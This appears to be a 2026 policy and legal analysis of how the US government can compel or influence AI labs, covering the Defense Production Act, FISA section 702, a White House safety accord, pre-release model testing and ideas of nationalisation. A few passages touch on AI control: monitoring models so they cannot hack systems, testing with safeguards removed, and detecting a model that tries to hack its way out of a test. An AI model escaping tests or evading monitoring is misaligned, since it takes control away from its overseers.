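| Title I, allocation | Decide who gets materials, services and facilities | None known |
| Title VII, section 705 | Demand information | Reports on large models under a 2023 order, since revoked |
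| Title VII, section 708 | Approve agreements between competitors and protect them from antitrust law | None known |

The Pentagon regularly uses priority orders to buy equipment, software and computer services. Such an order would require a lab to serve the military before its other customers. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

The government used the allocation power during the Korean War to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories, but has barely used it since. The president can control the distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that meeting defence needs in any other way would seriously disrupt civilian supply. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes both conditions.

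AI chips would probably meet these conditions more easily than a chatbot, because they are physical goods in short supply. An order giving the military first claim on a data centre's capacity would also require the operator to provide only its normal service. Such orders could deprive several labs of computing power, which is the route to near-nationalisation that *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes.

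The government has already used section 705 on AI labs. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report on their training, safety test results and model weights. The order is the broadest use of the DPA on the industry so far because it covered every lab above a computing threshold, but it only required labs to disclose information and did not make them change what they built. Republicans called it overreach, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The revocation did not remove the power to demand such reports, so a later president could bring them back without a new law.

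Section 708 is the provision that could most directly lead rival labs to act together. Competitors who agree to limit production or share their plans normally risk an antitrust case. Under section 708, officials can invite companies to draw up a joint plan for national defence. The attorney general must approve the plan and find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow the plan have a defence against antitrust claims. The government has used such agreements to secure merchant ships and tankers for the military, and to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

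AI labs could use an agreement of this kind to exchange test results on dangerous capabilities, pause training on the same day or pool their computing power. No lab would be legally required to join, but officials who wanted an agreement could remind a reluctant lab that they also had the power to issue priority orders. The labs might then act as a bloc under an agreement that some of them had joined under government pressure.

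### How long the act lasts

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, and those parts lapsed in October and November 2025. A defence law passed that December extended them to 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of part of the next funding law, would extend them to 11 December. The Senate passed the funding bill by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

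Trump signed H.R. 6500 on 2 September. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) mentions extensions for "a broad range of programs" without listing the Defense Production Act. If the final law kept the clause in the Senate draft, the act remains in force until 11 December 2026, and Congress would have to renew it again to extend it further. Section 708 has no expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes, so the protection for joint plans would remain even if the power to issue priority orders lapsed.

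A bill in the House would renew the act until 2031 but narrow Title I, so that the president could use priority orders only to address a national emergency or disaster he had declared, or a public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but no senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August. The change might not protect a lab for long, because the president decides when to declare a national emergency.

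### What Hegseth could have demanded from Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted Claude without Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hegseth never issued a Defense Production Act order, so nobody knows exactly what it would have required. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the order's legality would have depended on what the Pentagon demanded.

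A demand for priority access to the existing Claude service would have been the easiest to defend, but it would not have resolved the dispute, because the Pentagon already had Claude.

Removing the limits from the contract is a harder case. The government could argue that the product would not change, because the Pentagon would get a model with the same weights. It could also rely on the allocation power, which lets the president distribute services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of the service, and that it does not sell Claude to anyone without them.

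The Commerce Department's regulations partly support Anthropic. They let a company refuse a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. But Commerce can override both exceptions, and it answers to the same president as the Pentagon. Anthropic had already given the Pentagon looser terms than it gives ordinary customers, which makes it harder to argue that a change of terms creates a new product. Charlie Bullock, another legal analyst, thinks neither side has a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation arguably favours the government.

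Winning that argument might not have given the Pentagon everything it wanted, because Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse some tasks. The government might have had to order Anthropic to retrain the model to remove those refusals.

A retrained model looks much more like a new product. Some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, believe the Defense Production Act can force a company to make something it does not normally supply. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, argues that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant that. The government could respond that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology, which might cover retraining.

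Courts also apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress for a decision of great political or economic importance. According to Rozenshtein, the Supreme Court had recently used it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government could answer that the DPA plainly exists to let the president direct industry. That argument is convincing for a priority order covering existing services, but weaker for an order to redesign a model.

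In a similar case in 2015 and 2016, the FBI wanted Apple to write software that would help it unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that lets courts issue orders in support of their work. A federal magistrate judge in New York refused to order this, finding that the government was asking for a power Congress had chosen not to grant. The government's position against Anthropic would be stronger because the DPA expressly allows compulsion. But the FBI's demand was like forced retraining in one important way, because Apple would have had to build something that undermined the security of its own product.

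### Is forced retraining compelled speech?

The First Amendment protects people and companies from having to express views they reject. Anthropic could argue that training a model involves editorial choices because the company decides what values Claude's answers should reflect. On this argument, an order to remove Claude's objections to surveillance would be like ordering a newspaper to change its editorial position.

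In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic choices about what to publish are protected expression. Several justices questioned how far that principle extends, and legal scholars disagree about whether it covers AI models.

The government could argue that a model's output in a classified military system is not Anthropic's speech to the public. Refusing to guide a drone also seems more like conduct than expression. Anthropic's argument would be more persuasive if the order changed how Claude discussed surveillance with ordinary users. A court might therefore protect some parts of the model's training but not others, even though engineers may not be able to change them separately.

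Bullock expected that if Hegseth had issued a formal order, Anthropic would have complied under protest, because refusing could be a crime, and immediately asked a court to suspend the order. A court can sometimes do this within days, much faster than most of the litigation over the supply-chain risk designation. But a later ruling might not easily undo the effects of an order to retrain a model. Anthropic might already have lost months of research time and created a model it did not want to exist.

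### The threat as leverage

Baker notes that officials can sometimes get what they want because a legal power exists, without invoking it. Hegseth could have hoped for this with Anthropic, but the company refused, and the administration apparently dropped the idea. The episode shows that Hegseth was willing to claim the power to direct a lab, but it does not establish that he had that power.

Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, objected. Warren said Congress had not written the DPA to let officials "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Jennifer Huddleston, a technology scholar at the Cato Institute, warned that blacklisting Anthropic would show other companies how far the government would go to change their products. The law firm commentary by Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) described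 the threat as an attempt to redesign an AI company's safety architecture, made by an administration that had promised less regulation.

Hegseth's two threats were also hard to reconcile. He would have had to argue that the military needed Claude to justify a DPA order, but he had to argue that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use to justify the supply-chain risk designation. He could have said without contradiction that Claude was essential but unsafe under Anthropic's terms, though he would then have had to explain why other labs' models could not replace it.

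### Foreign dealings and communications networks

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president regulate or ban dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring a national emergency over a serious foreign threat. Most American sanctions rest on this law. A president could use it to stop a lab from selling to a particular country, working with a foreign partner or taking a foreign investor's money.

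The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) would be a poor basis for ordering a lab to build a weapon system, because a contract between an American lab and the Pentagon does not normally involve foreign property. IEEPA does allow the president to "direct and compel" some dealings, and officials might argue that this gives them authority over the several American labs that have foreign shareholders. After the tariff ruling, however, they could not count on a court to accept such a broad reading.

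Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close facilities for wire communication, or put them under government control, during a war or a threat of war. It gives the president similar powers over radio in a wider range of emergencies. The law predates the internet, so courts would have to decide whether a data centre counts as a wire communication facility. If it did, the government could disconnect a chatbot or take over the equipment that serves it. But control of the equipment would not by itself oblige researchers to train a new model, so the law gives the government more power to block a lab than to direct its research.

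### The steel mills and *Youngstown*

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. Steelworkers were about to strike, and Truman feared that the army would run out of weapons. The steel companies sued. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no authority to seize the mills, and he gave them back less than two months after taking them.

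Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to act must come from a law or the Constitution. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize factories in labour disputes and had rejected the idea. Other laws allowed seizures in some circumstances, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions.

Judges now more often follow Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised the action, uncertain when Congress had said nothing, and weakest when the president acted against Congress's wishes. A president who seized an AI lab without authority from Congress would therefore be in a weak legal position, especially since Congress let the DPA's requisition power expire in 1953. A provision of the Selective Service Act still lets the government take over a plant that refuses certain military orders,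 but it refers to "articles or materials", and no court has decided whether an AI model is either.

*Youngstown* gives much less protection against an order that a law authorises. If a court decided that the DPA covered forced retraining, Jackson's opinion would favour the government. The case also shows that judges can reject a claim of necessity even in wartime. The justices ruled against Truman while American soldiers were fighting in Korea, and quickly enough to end the seizure.

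### The telephone companies after September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration began collecting international communications and large volumes of telephone and internet records. The National Security Agency (NSA) needed the help of American telephone companies, whose networks carried much of this traffic. The administration bypassed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which normally required court approval for each target, because it considered the procedure too burdensome.

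The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2007 that officials had regularly sent participating companies letters saying that the president had authorised the programme. Nearly all the letters also said that the attorney general had found it lawful. The companies had no court order to check, and the programme's secrecy made it difficult for them to consult anyone outside the government.

The New York Times revealed the warrantless surveillance in December 2005. In May 2006 USA Today reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had given the NSA customers' call records. Verizon and BellSouth denied having a contract to supply them in bulk, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm that part of its report. The evidence about AT&T was stronger. Mark Klein, a former AT&T technician, described a secret room in San Francisco where equipment received copies of internet traffic from the company's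 network.

Qwest, a telephone company based in Denver, refused to give the government its customers' phone records. According to a statement from the lawyer for its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, the government asked for the records in the autumn of 2001. Nacchio asked whether it had a warrant or other legal process and learned that it had none. He concluded that handing over the records would break the law, and he kept refusing until he left the company in June 2002.

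Nacchio later claimed in court that the NSA had denied Qwest contracts as punishment for rejecting an earlier request. He was defending himself against insider trading charges, and the lost contracts would have helped explain his optimism about Qwest's income. A jury convicted him in 2007, and his claim of retaliation remains unproven. Qwest stayed in business, so a large company was able to refuse a secret request during a national crisis.

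Customers filed dozens of lawsuits against the companies that had allegedly helped. In July 2008 Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which required judges to dismiss such a suit if the attorney general certified that the company had acted on written assurances that the programme was lawful. A federal judge dismissed the main cases in 2009, an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

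Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) describes section 702, a part of the same 2008 law, as a way to legalise the wiretapping after the fact. Defenders of the immunity argued that companies should not be held liable for trusting the government in an emergency. Both views can be right, but executives also learned from the law that complying with a doubtful request might be safer than it looked, because Congress could protect them later.

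For AI labs, this is a closer precedent for secret cooperation than the DPA. It involved more than one private company, left them separately owned, and stayed secret for about four years. Like informal guidance in China, it did not require a published order. But the NSA mainly wanted access to data and equipment the companies already had. Redesigning a model would involve many more engineers, any of whom could refuse or tell a journalist.

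### How section 702 works

Section 702 replaced the informal letters with a legal procedure. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA court, to approve rules for choosing targets and handling their messages. If the court approves, the government can send directives to communications companies without a separate court order for each target. The targets must be foreigners who the agencies reasonably believe are outside the United States. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025.

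Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but surveillance continued because the FISA court had approved a new one-year certification in March, and existing authorisations and directives legally remain valid until they expire. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that companies are still protected from lawsuits if they comply and face contempt of court if they defy an order. It is less clear whether the government could send a directive to a lab that did not already have one when the law lapsed.

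### Whether an AI lab can receive a directive

Section 702 applies to "electronic communication service providers". These include telephone carriers, services that let users send or receive electronic communications, and companies that offer the public computer storage or processing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

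Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that chatbot companies fit these last two categories under the Stored Communications Act, which governs how police obtain stored messages. For more than 20 years, courts have treated data passing between a browser and a website as an electronic communication, although no human receives it. A question to ChatGPT and its answer are very similar to that data. She also found that a Homeland Security agent cited the act when applying for a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, though she acknowledges that the agent may have reused a standard form.

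Pfefferkorn does not discuss section 702, but her reasoning would probably apply to it because it covers the same two types of service. A lab might object that a chatbot only processes a user's words and does not carry them to another person. That could keep the chatbot from counting as a messaging service, but it is a weaker argument against counting it as computer processing offered to the public.

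One company has successfully argued that the law did not cover part of its business. According to Haska's (2024) summary of the case, the FISA court found that the unnamed company's service did not let users send or receive communications and that the company had no access to such communications. An appeals court agreed and noted that Congress could update the law. The law firm ZwillGen advises that a company has a better chance of winning if its service doesn't help users communicate or if it has no technical access to their messages.

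In 2024 Congress extended the definition to other service providers with access to equipment used to send or store communications, with exceptions for places such as homes and restaurants. A lab that runs a public chatbot and stores its conversations would now find it very hard to avoid a directive, though a lab that only publishes open weights may have nothing to hand over.

There is little public evidence of how often labs receive such directives. Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 national security requests for 2024, a range that combines FISA demands with other types of request, so it may have received none. OpenAI counted 75 ordinary legal requests for users' content in the second half of 2025, but it reports national security requests separately because the government restricts how companies publish them.

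### What a lab would have to do, and whether it could refuse

A lab that received a directive would have to give the government the information and technical help needed to collect a target's communications, and keep the work secret. If the NSA targeted a foreign official who used Claude in Paris, it could demand the official's questions and Claude's answers. The agency could not lawfully target an American this way, although it might collect an American's messages to the official.

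A section 702 directive would be a poor way to obtain an unreleased model, because a model's weights are not a target's communications. It would be even harder to use one to make the lab secretly change Claude so that it wrote insecure code for foreign customers. The lab might have to build a tool for copying conversations, but sabotaging a model goes well beyond helping to collect them. ZwillGen notes that traditional FISA orders, which concern individual targets, can demand assistance from a wider range of people than section 702 can.

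A lab that wanted to resist could ask the FISA court to cancel or change the directive. If it stopped complying, the government could ask the court to order it to comply, and the court would typically have up to 30 days to rule, according to Defense One (2026). Unlike a company facing a demand under China's intelligence law, the lab could get a decision from a judge. But the hearing would be secret, so the lab could not easily seek public support the way Anthropic did against the Pentagon.

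Yahoo tried to refuse a directive issued under the temporary law that preceded section 702, arguing that the surveillance was unconstitutional. The government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day, and Yahoo lost the case in 2008. According to the Brennan Center, a policy institute that wants stronger limits on surveillance, the FISA court ruled that Yahoo had to comply even though the law behind the directive had expired.

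Companies have sometimes resisted complying with section 702 when it was about to lapse. In April 2024, for example, one provider told the NSA that it would stop complying and another suggested that it might, according to people familiar with the matter cited in an article carried by Press Herald. Congress renewed the law soon afterwards. In November 2026 Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified that the latest lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. He still wanted Congress to act soon so that internet companies would not start refusing to comply, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

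Congress had not settled the renewal by 18 November. Supporters wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, while civil liberties groups wanted a separate debate on whether to require agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' messages. Such a requirement would not protect the official in Paris. If Congress does nothing, the current certification runs out on 17 March 2027, according to the Brennan Center. The government would then generally need a court order for each target, but a lab that received one would still have to obey it.

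## US influence without orders: the White House accord, model testing and equity stakes

American labs also do things for their government that no law requires. In 2026 they let officials test unreleased models and signed a safety pledge with President Trump. The US government has bought shares in one chipmaker and claimed part of another's revenue. A voluntary arrangement can still limit a lab's independence if the officials who propose it can punish a refusal in other ways.

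### The accord's four promises

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord covers today's models. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to adopt the term.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promised to:

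1. monitor what its models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, especially on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking into systems;
2. give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that problems get fixed;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee this work and receive the reports.

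The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They wrote that it "may make sense" to turn the four steps into law as the technology develops.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise the companies. The accord also doesn't name the auditors or specify what they must test, so a company could choose a lenient auditor.

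The promises may still have legal consequences. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive the public, might punish a lab that publicly made these commitments and then broke them. A lab that openly withdrew from the accord would be harder to accuse of deception.

The White House accord is weak evidence that the government can direct labs, because the companies mostly promised to do things that some of them were already doing. President Biden obtained similar voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023, and many labs already had internal safety teams, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Alibaba's "common prosperity" pledge, made months after a record fine, was stronger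 evidence of government direction because it committed the company to new spending.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

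The Force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It will also recommend what role the federal government should play and look at how companies report hacks and other incidents, according to Reuters, as relayed in STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). No recommendations were public by late November.

The Force's leaders already have considerable power over the labs. Michael wrote the memorandum that called Anthropic a "hostile party". Ferguson's agency enforces antitrust law and could also enforce the accord's promises. Even if the Force never gets the power to issue orders, a lab that rejected its advice would have to deal with some of the same officials on other matters.

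On 5 November the Justice Department set up its own task force to work with Clayton's and keep foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters from compromising American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Engadget also expects the Democratic majorities elected that month to investigate technology companies' dealings with the administration, which would give labs a reason to be less accommodating.

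Trump's officials had not said by early November how they would check whether companies were keeping their promises, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

### Testing models before release

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic under agreements dating from 2024. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to match the administration's priorities. The Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American lab now took part, but its list omitted Meta.

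According to CAISI's announcement of the agreements, the labs give it access to models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then measure what a model would do for someone who got past its safeguards. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can be done on classified systems. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

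Labs also benefit from the testing. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June, argued that the government has classified intelligence and expertise in biological and nuclear defence that no private company can match. A lab can't easily judge alone whether its model would help someone build a weapon, because some of the knowledge it would need is secret.

But the tests also show officials a model's weaknesses before anyone else learns of them. If CAISI found a dangerous ability in a model that a lab had volunteered for testing, Commerce could use the finding to justify imposing a licence requirement on that lab, like the one it imposed on Anthropic in June.

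Trump's executive order of 2 June created a second process for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a benchmark that officials develop in secret. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to select.

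The White House presented the finished framework to leading companies on 4 August and decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. A source familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either condition.

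The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. A lab that publishes its weights would therefore face fewer delays, but some customers might prefer a closed model that the government had reviewed.

During the review, the developer's own employees would reportedly have only limited access to the model. Labs use their best unreleased models in their own research, so this could slow a lab's next research project as well as the release of its next product, which would be a significant burden for a voluntary process.

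The three arrangements do not cover exactly the same companies:

| Company | CAISI agreement, May 2026 | Named as attending the August briefing | Signed the accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, renegotiated | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes, renegotiated | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes |
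| Nvidia | No | Yes | Yes |

### Who controls the testers

The White House has taken closer control of CAISI since the spring. In April it forced out a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and The Washington Post reported that his ties to the company worried officials. While the administration was finishing its executive order on testing, officials told CAISI to take down the announcement of its May agreements. After Trump signed the order in June, they told it to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

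In October The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still no permanent director. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

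Some people think working closer to the president could bring CAISI more money and attention. Critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry. Officials could also exaggerate a fault in a model from a company they dislike. If CAISI published its results, outside researchers could check them for either kind of bias.

Michelle De Mooy, a policy consultant, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), she asks for published thresholds and deadlines. She notes that encryption export rules long stated the key length at which a product needed review, while the government kept its assessment methods secret.

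### What happens if a lab declines

A lab that declines testing breaks no law, and the June order does not authorise mandatory licensing. But the order expressly preserves agencies' existing powers and gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. Commerce could therefore argue that its letter to Anthropic was consistent with the order.

De Mooy thinks labs have probably decided that resisting would be worse for them than complying. She points to the 19 days when Anthropic's newest models were offline and to OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6. Adam Thierer of R Street calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

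Anthropic's experience only partly supports this view, because the company had not refused to let the government test its models. Meta is a better test of what happens to a lab outside the system, because it was not among the five companies with CAISI agreements in May. It released its July model without any known penalty, though it was trailing the leading labs at the time.

The clearest sign of pressure came in July, when Kessler warned that the Commerce Department had "tools" for labs that did not follow the voluntary process. No leading lab has openly refused a test, so we don't know whether the department would use those tools against a lab just for refusing.

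### Shares in Intel and a cut of Nvidia's sales

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel, the American chipmaker, for $8.9 billion, using grants that Intel had already won but not yet received. Two weeks earlier Trump had publicly called for Intel's chief executive to resign.

According to Intel's announcement, the government got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. This gives Washington less formal control than a 1 per cent golden share can give Beijing. The Intel stake also gives Washington little influence over AI labs, which train their models mainly on chips from Nvidia and other suppliers. That influence could grow if Intel's factories began making those chips.

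In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, in return for export licences. Critics objected that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. When Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chip to China that December, he raised the government's share to 25 per cent.

Nvidia had to pay or give up the Chinese sales that needed a licence, so the government was using its power to block those sales as a way to get money. But the payment gives the government no vote in Nvidia's decisions and no say over which American labs get chips. The payment may even favour Chinese labs slightly, because Washington earns more when they buy more.

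The government has stronger ways to influence labs through their chip suppliers. Without owning any shares, it can restrict exports, and under the Defense Production Act it might redirect scarce computing to the military.

### Amodei's call for a common pace

Sometimes the labs themselves ask for coordination. A letter called *Pacing the Frontier* raised the idea in July 2026, and Dario Amodei took it up on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in the labs, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and xAI's Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right."

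A lab can invite evaluators in on its own, but slowing down alone is much harder because its customers and researchers may leave for a competitor that keeps going. If the leading American labs slowed down together, none would lose ground to the others, although Chinese labs might catch up. A government could help by applying the same limit to every lab and punishing any that broke it.

The administration has so far shown little interest in this. The accord that Trump signed 17 days after the essay included outside evaluators and regular meetings, but no promise about pace. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News. A joint slowdown by the labs would not show that Washington had forced it, since some of their leaders wanted to coordinate before the government did.

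### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement between rival labs to delay their models could break that law, even if they all wanted to prevent an accident. Customers who proved they had lost money could recover three times their losses.

Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI, and warns that the accord's regular meetings may raise similar concerns. The suits do not prove that the companies agreed on anything, but they give a lab's lawyers a reason to keep its managers from discussing release dates with competitors.

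Informal support from the White House would not protect the labs from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies had no immunity for a scheme to raise petrol prices, even if officials had known about it and gone along with it. The labs could seek formal protection for a joint plan under the Defense Production Act, or ask Congress for a law that set the same limits for everyone. Companies may generally lobby together for a law even if it would reduce competition.

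The risk also depends on what the labs agree to. If they share a method for detecting when a model tries to hack its way out of a test, each can still release its products whenever it likes. An agreement not to train a larger model before a certain date would be much harder to defend.

### When common rules create common dependence

Shared safety commitments could also make the labs depend on the same few people. If every lab hired the same auditor, one mistaken finding could delay all their models. Government testing already carries some of this risk, because the NSA's director decides which models the June framework covers.

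Supporters of common rules can answer that the rules leave the companies' ownership and research separate. Airlines follow the same maintenance rules and still compete on routes and fares. Under the accord, each company keeps its own board, chooses its own auditor, and does not have to share its model weights or research plans with competitors.

This is a good defense of the accord as the companies signed it, but it is harder to apply to government testing while the criteria stay secret. Nolan reports that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the accord's principles, and that its co-sponsor Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to oversee the labs so that the public can see and question the agency's decisions. A published law would make it harder for officials to treat one lab worse than another without explanation, though it would not make the labs less dependent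 on the government.

Imposing a common pace on the labs would reduce their independence more than common safety checks would, because when to train and release the next model is one of the most important decisions a lab makes. If officials enforced a shared timetable, the labs would keep their own shareholders and research teams but would no longer decide how fast to move.

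## Whether several labs under one government amount to one project

Labs that kept to a common timetable would be a bloc, but they would still have separate researchers, models and owners. In a single project, they would pool their best models and computing power and answer to one chain of command. Some forecasters think national security concerns will push the American labs into such a project. Others expect the US government to get what it wants from the labs while they remain separate companies.

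### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In "The Project", a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He expects the leading labs to merge "voluntarily", Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

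Aschenbrenner thinks private companies cannot stop Chinese spies from stealing their model weights. He also thinks that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and that competing labs would struggle to slow down together if they ran into a safety problem.

He doubts that the state will literally take over the companies. He expects a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government. Boeing built bombers with the military and then used the technology in its 707 airliner, and he expects the labs to return to civilian products in a similar way.

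Little of this had happened by late November 2026. Aschenbrenner expected a frightening demonstration, such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure, to persuade the US government to act. Claude's hacking skills alarmed officials that year, but the officials responded with a licence requirement and more testing. The labs have not merged and still compete for customers. The forecast could still come true, but a great deal would have to change in the roughly two years before his deadline.

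Kannegieter (2024), in Lawfare, thought Aschenbrenner's claim that AGI was imminent relied on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that the forecast encourages the outcome it predicts more than it describes it, because officials who come to see AI as a race for national survival are more likely to start one. If so, a government project in 2028 would be weak evidence that the project had been inevitable.

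### Soft nationalization

Two months later, Cheng and Katzke (2024) argued in *Soft Nationalization* that the US government would not need to merge the labs. They expected officials to gain control gradually by combining partial measures, and to take companies over only as a last resort. Several labs belong to companies worth more than $1 trillion that have built their plans around AI. Taking over those labs would be expensive, set off fights in court and in Congress, and end the competition that had helped the United States take the lead.

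They listed 13 groups of measures, each ranging from mild to severe. American officials have since used some of them, mostly the milder ones, on labs.

| Measure on the 2024 list | Use on American labs by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs | Required from 2023; revoked in January 2025 |
| Government access to models before release | Voluntary agreements with most leading labs |
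| Lists of approved customers | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, for a few weeks in mid-2026 |
| Government shareholding | None known in a lab; about 10 per cent of Intel |
| Government seats on the board or approval of executives | None known |
| Travel limits on researchers | None known |
| Central allocation of computing power | None known |

This record fits Cheng and Katzke's forecast better than Aschenbrenner's, but government control hasn't grown as steadily as they expected. Commerce withdrew its licence requirement for Claude after 18 days, and Trump cancelled Biden's reporting rule. Officials may find it easier to bring back a measure they have already used, but so far they have given up some powers while trying out others.

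The term "soft nationalization" is also too broad. Drug companies need government approval for their products and nuclear plants host government inspectors, yet few people would call either industry nationalized. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it explains. A government could control every military use of AI without owning a lab, or own a tenth of a lab and have no say in its research.

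Supporters of the gradual account can answer that judging each measure separately hides the pattern. The Council on Foreign Relations makes this argument about the Trump administration's interventions in the American economy generally. The labs are also becoming easier for a government to control. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard points out that they now control land, buildings, power supplies and huge numbers of chips, so they increasingly resemble the heavy industries that governments have redirected before. But a government that redirected a lab's data centres would still need researchers who know how to train models.

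### What keeps American labs apart

Each lab has its own code, training methods and trade secrets, so an order to change every leading model would have to go through separate managers and engineers at each company. Shareholders would also resist a merger that handed a valuable model to competitors.

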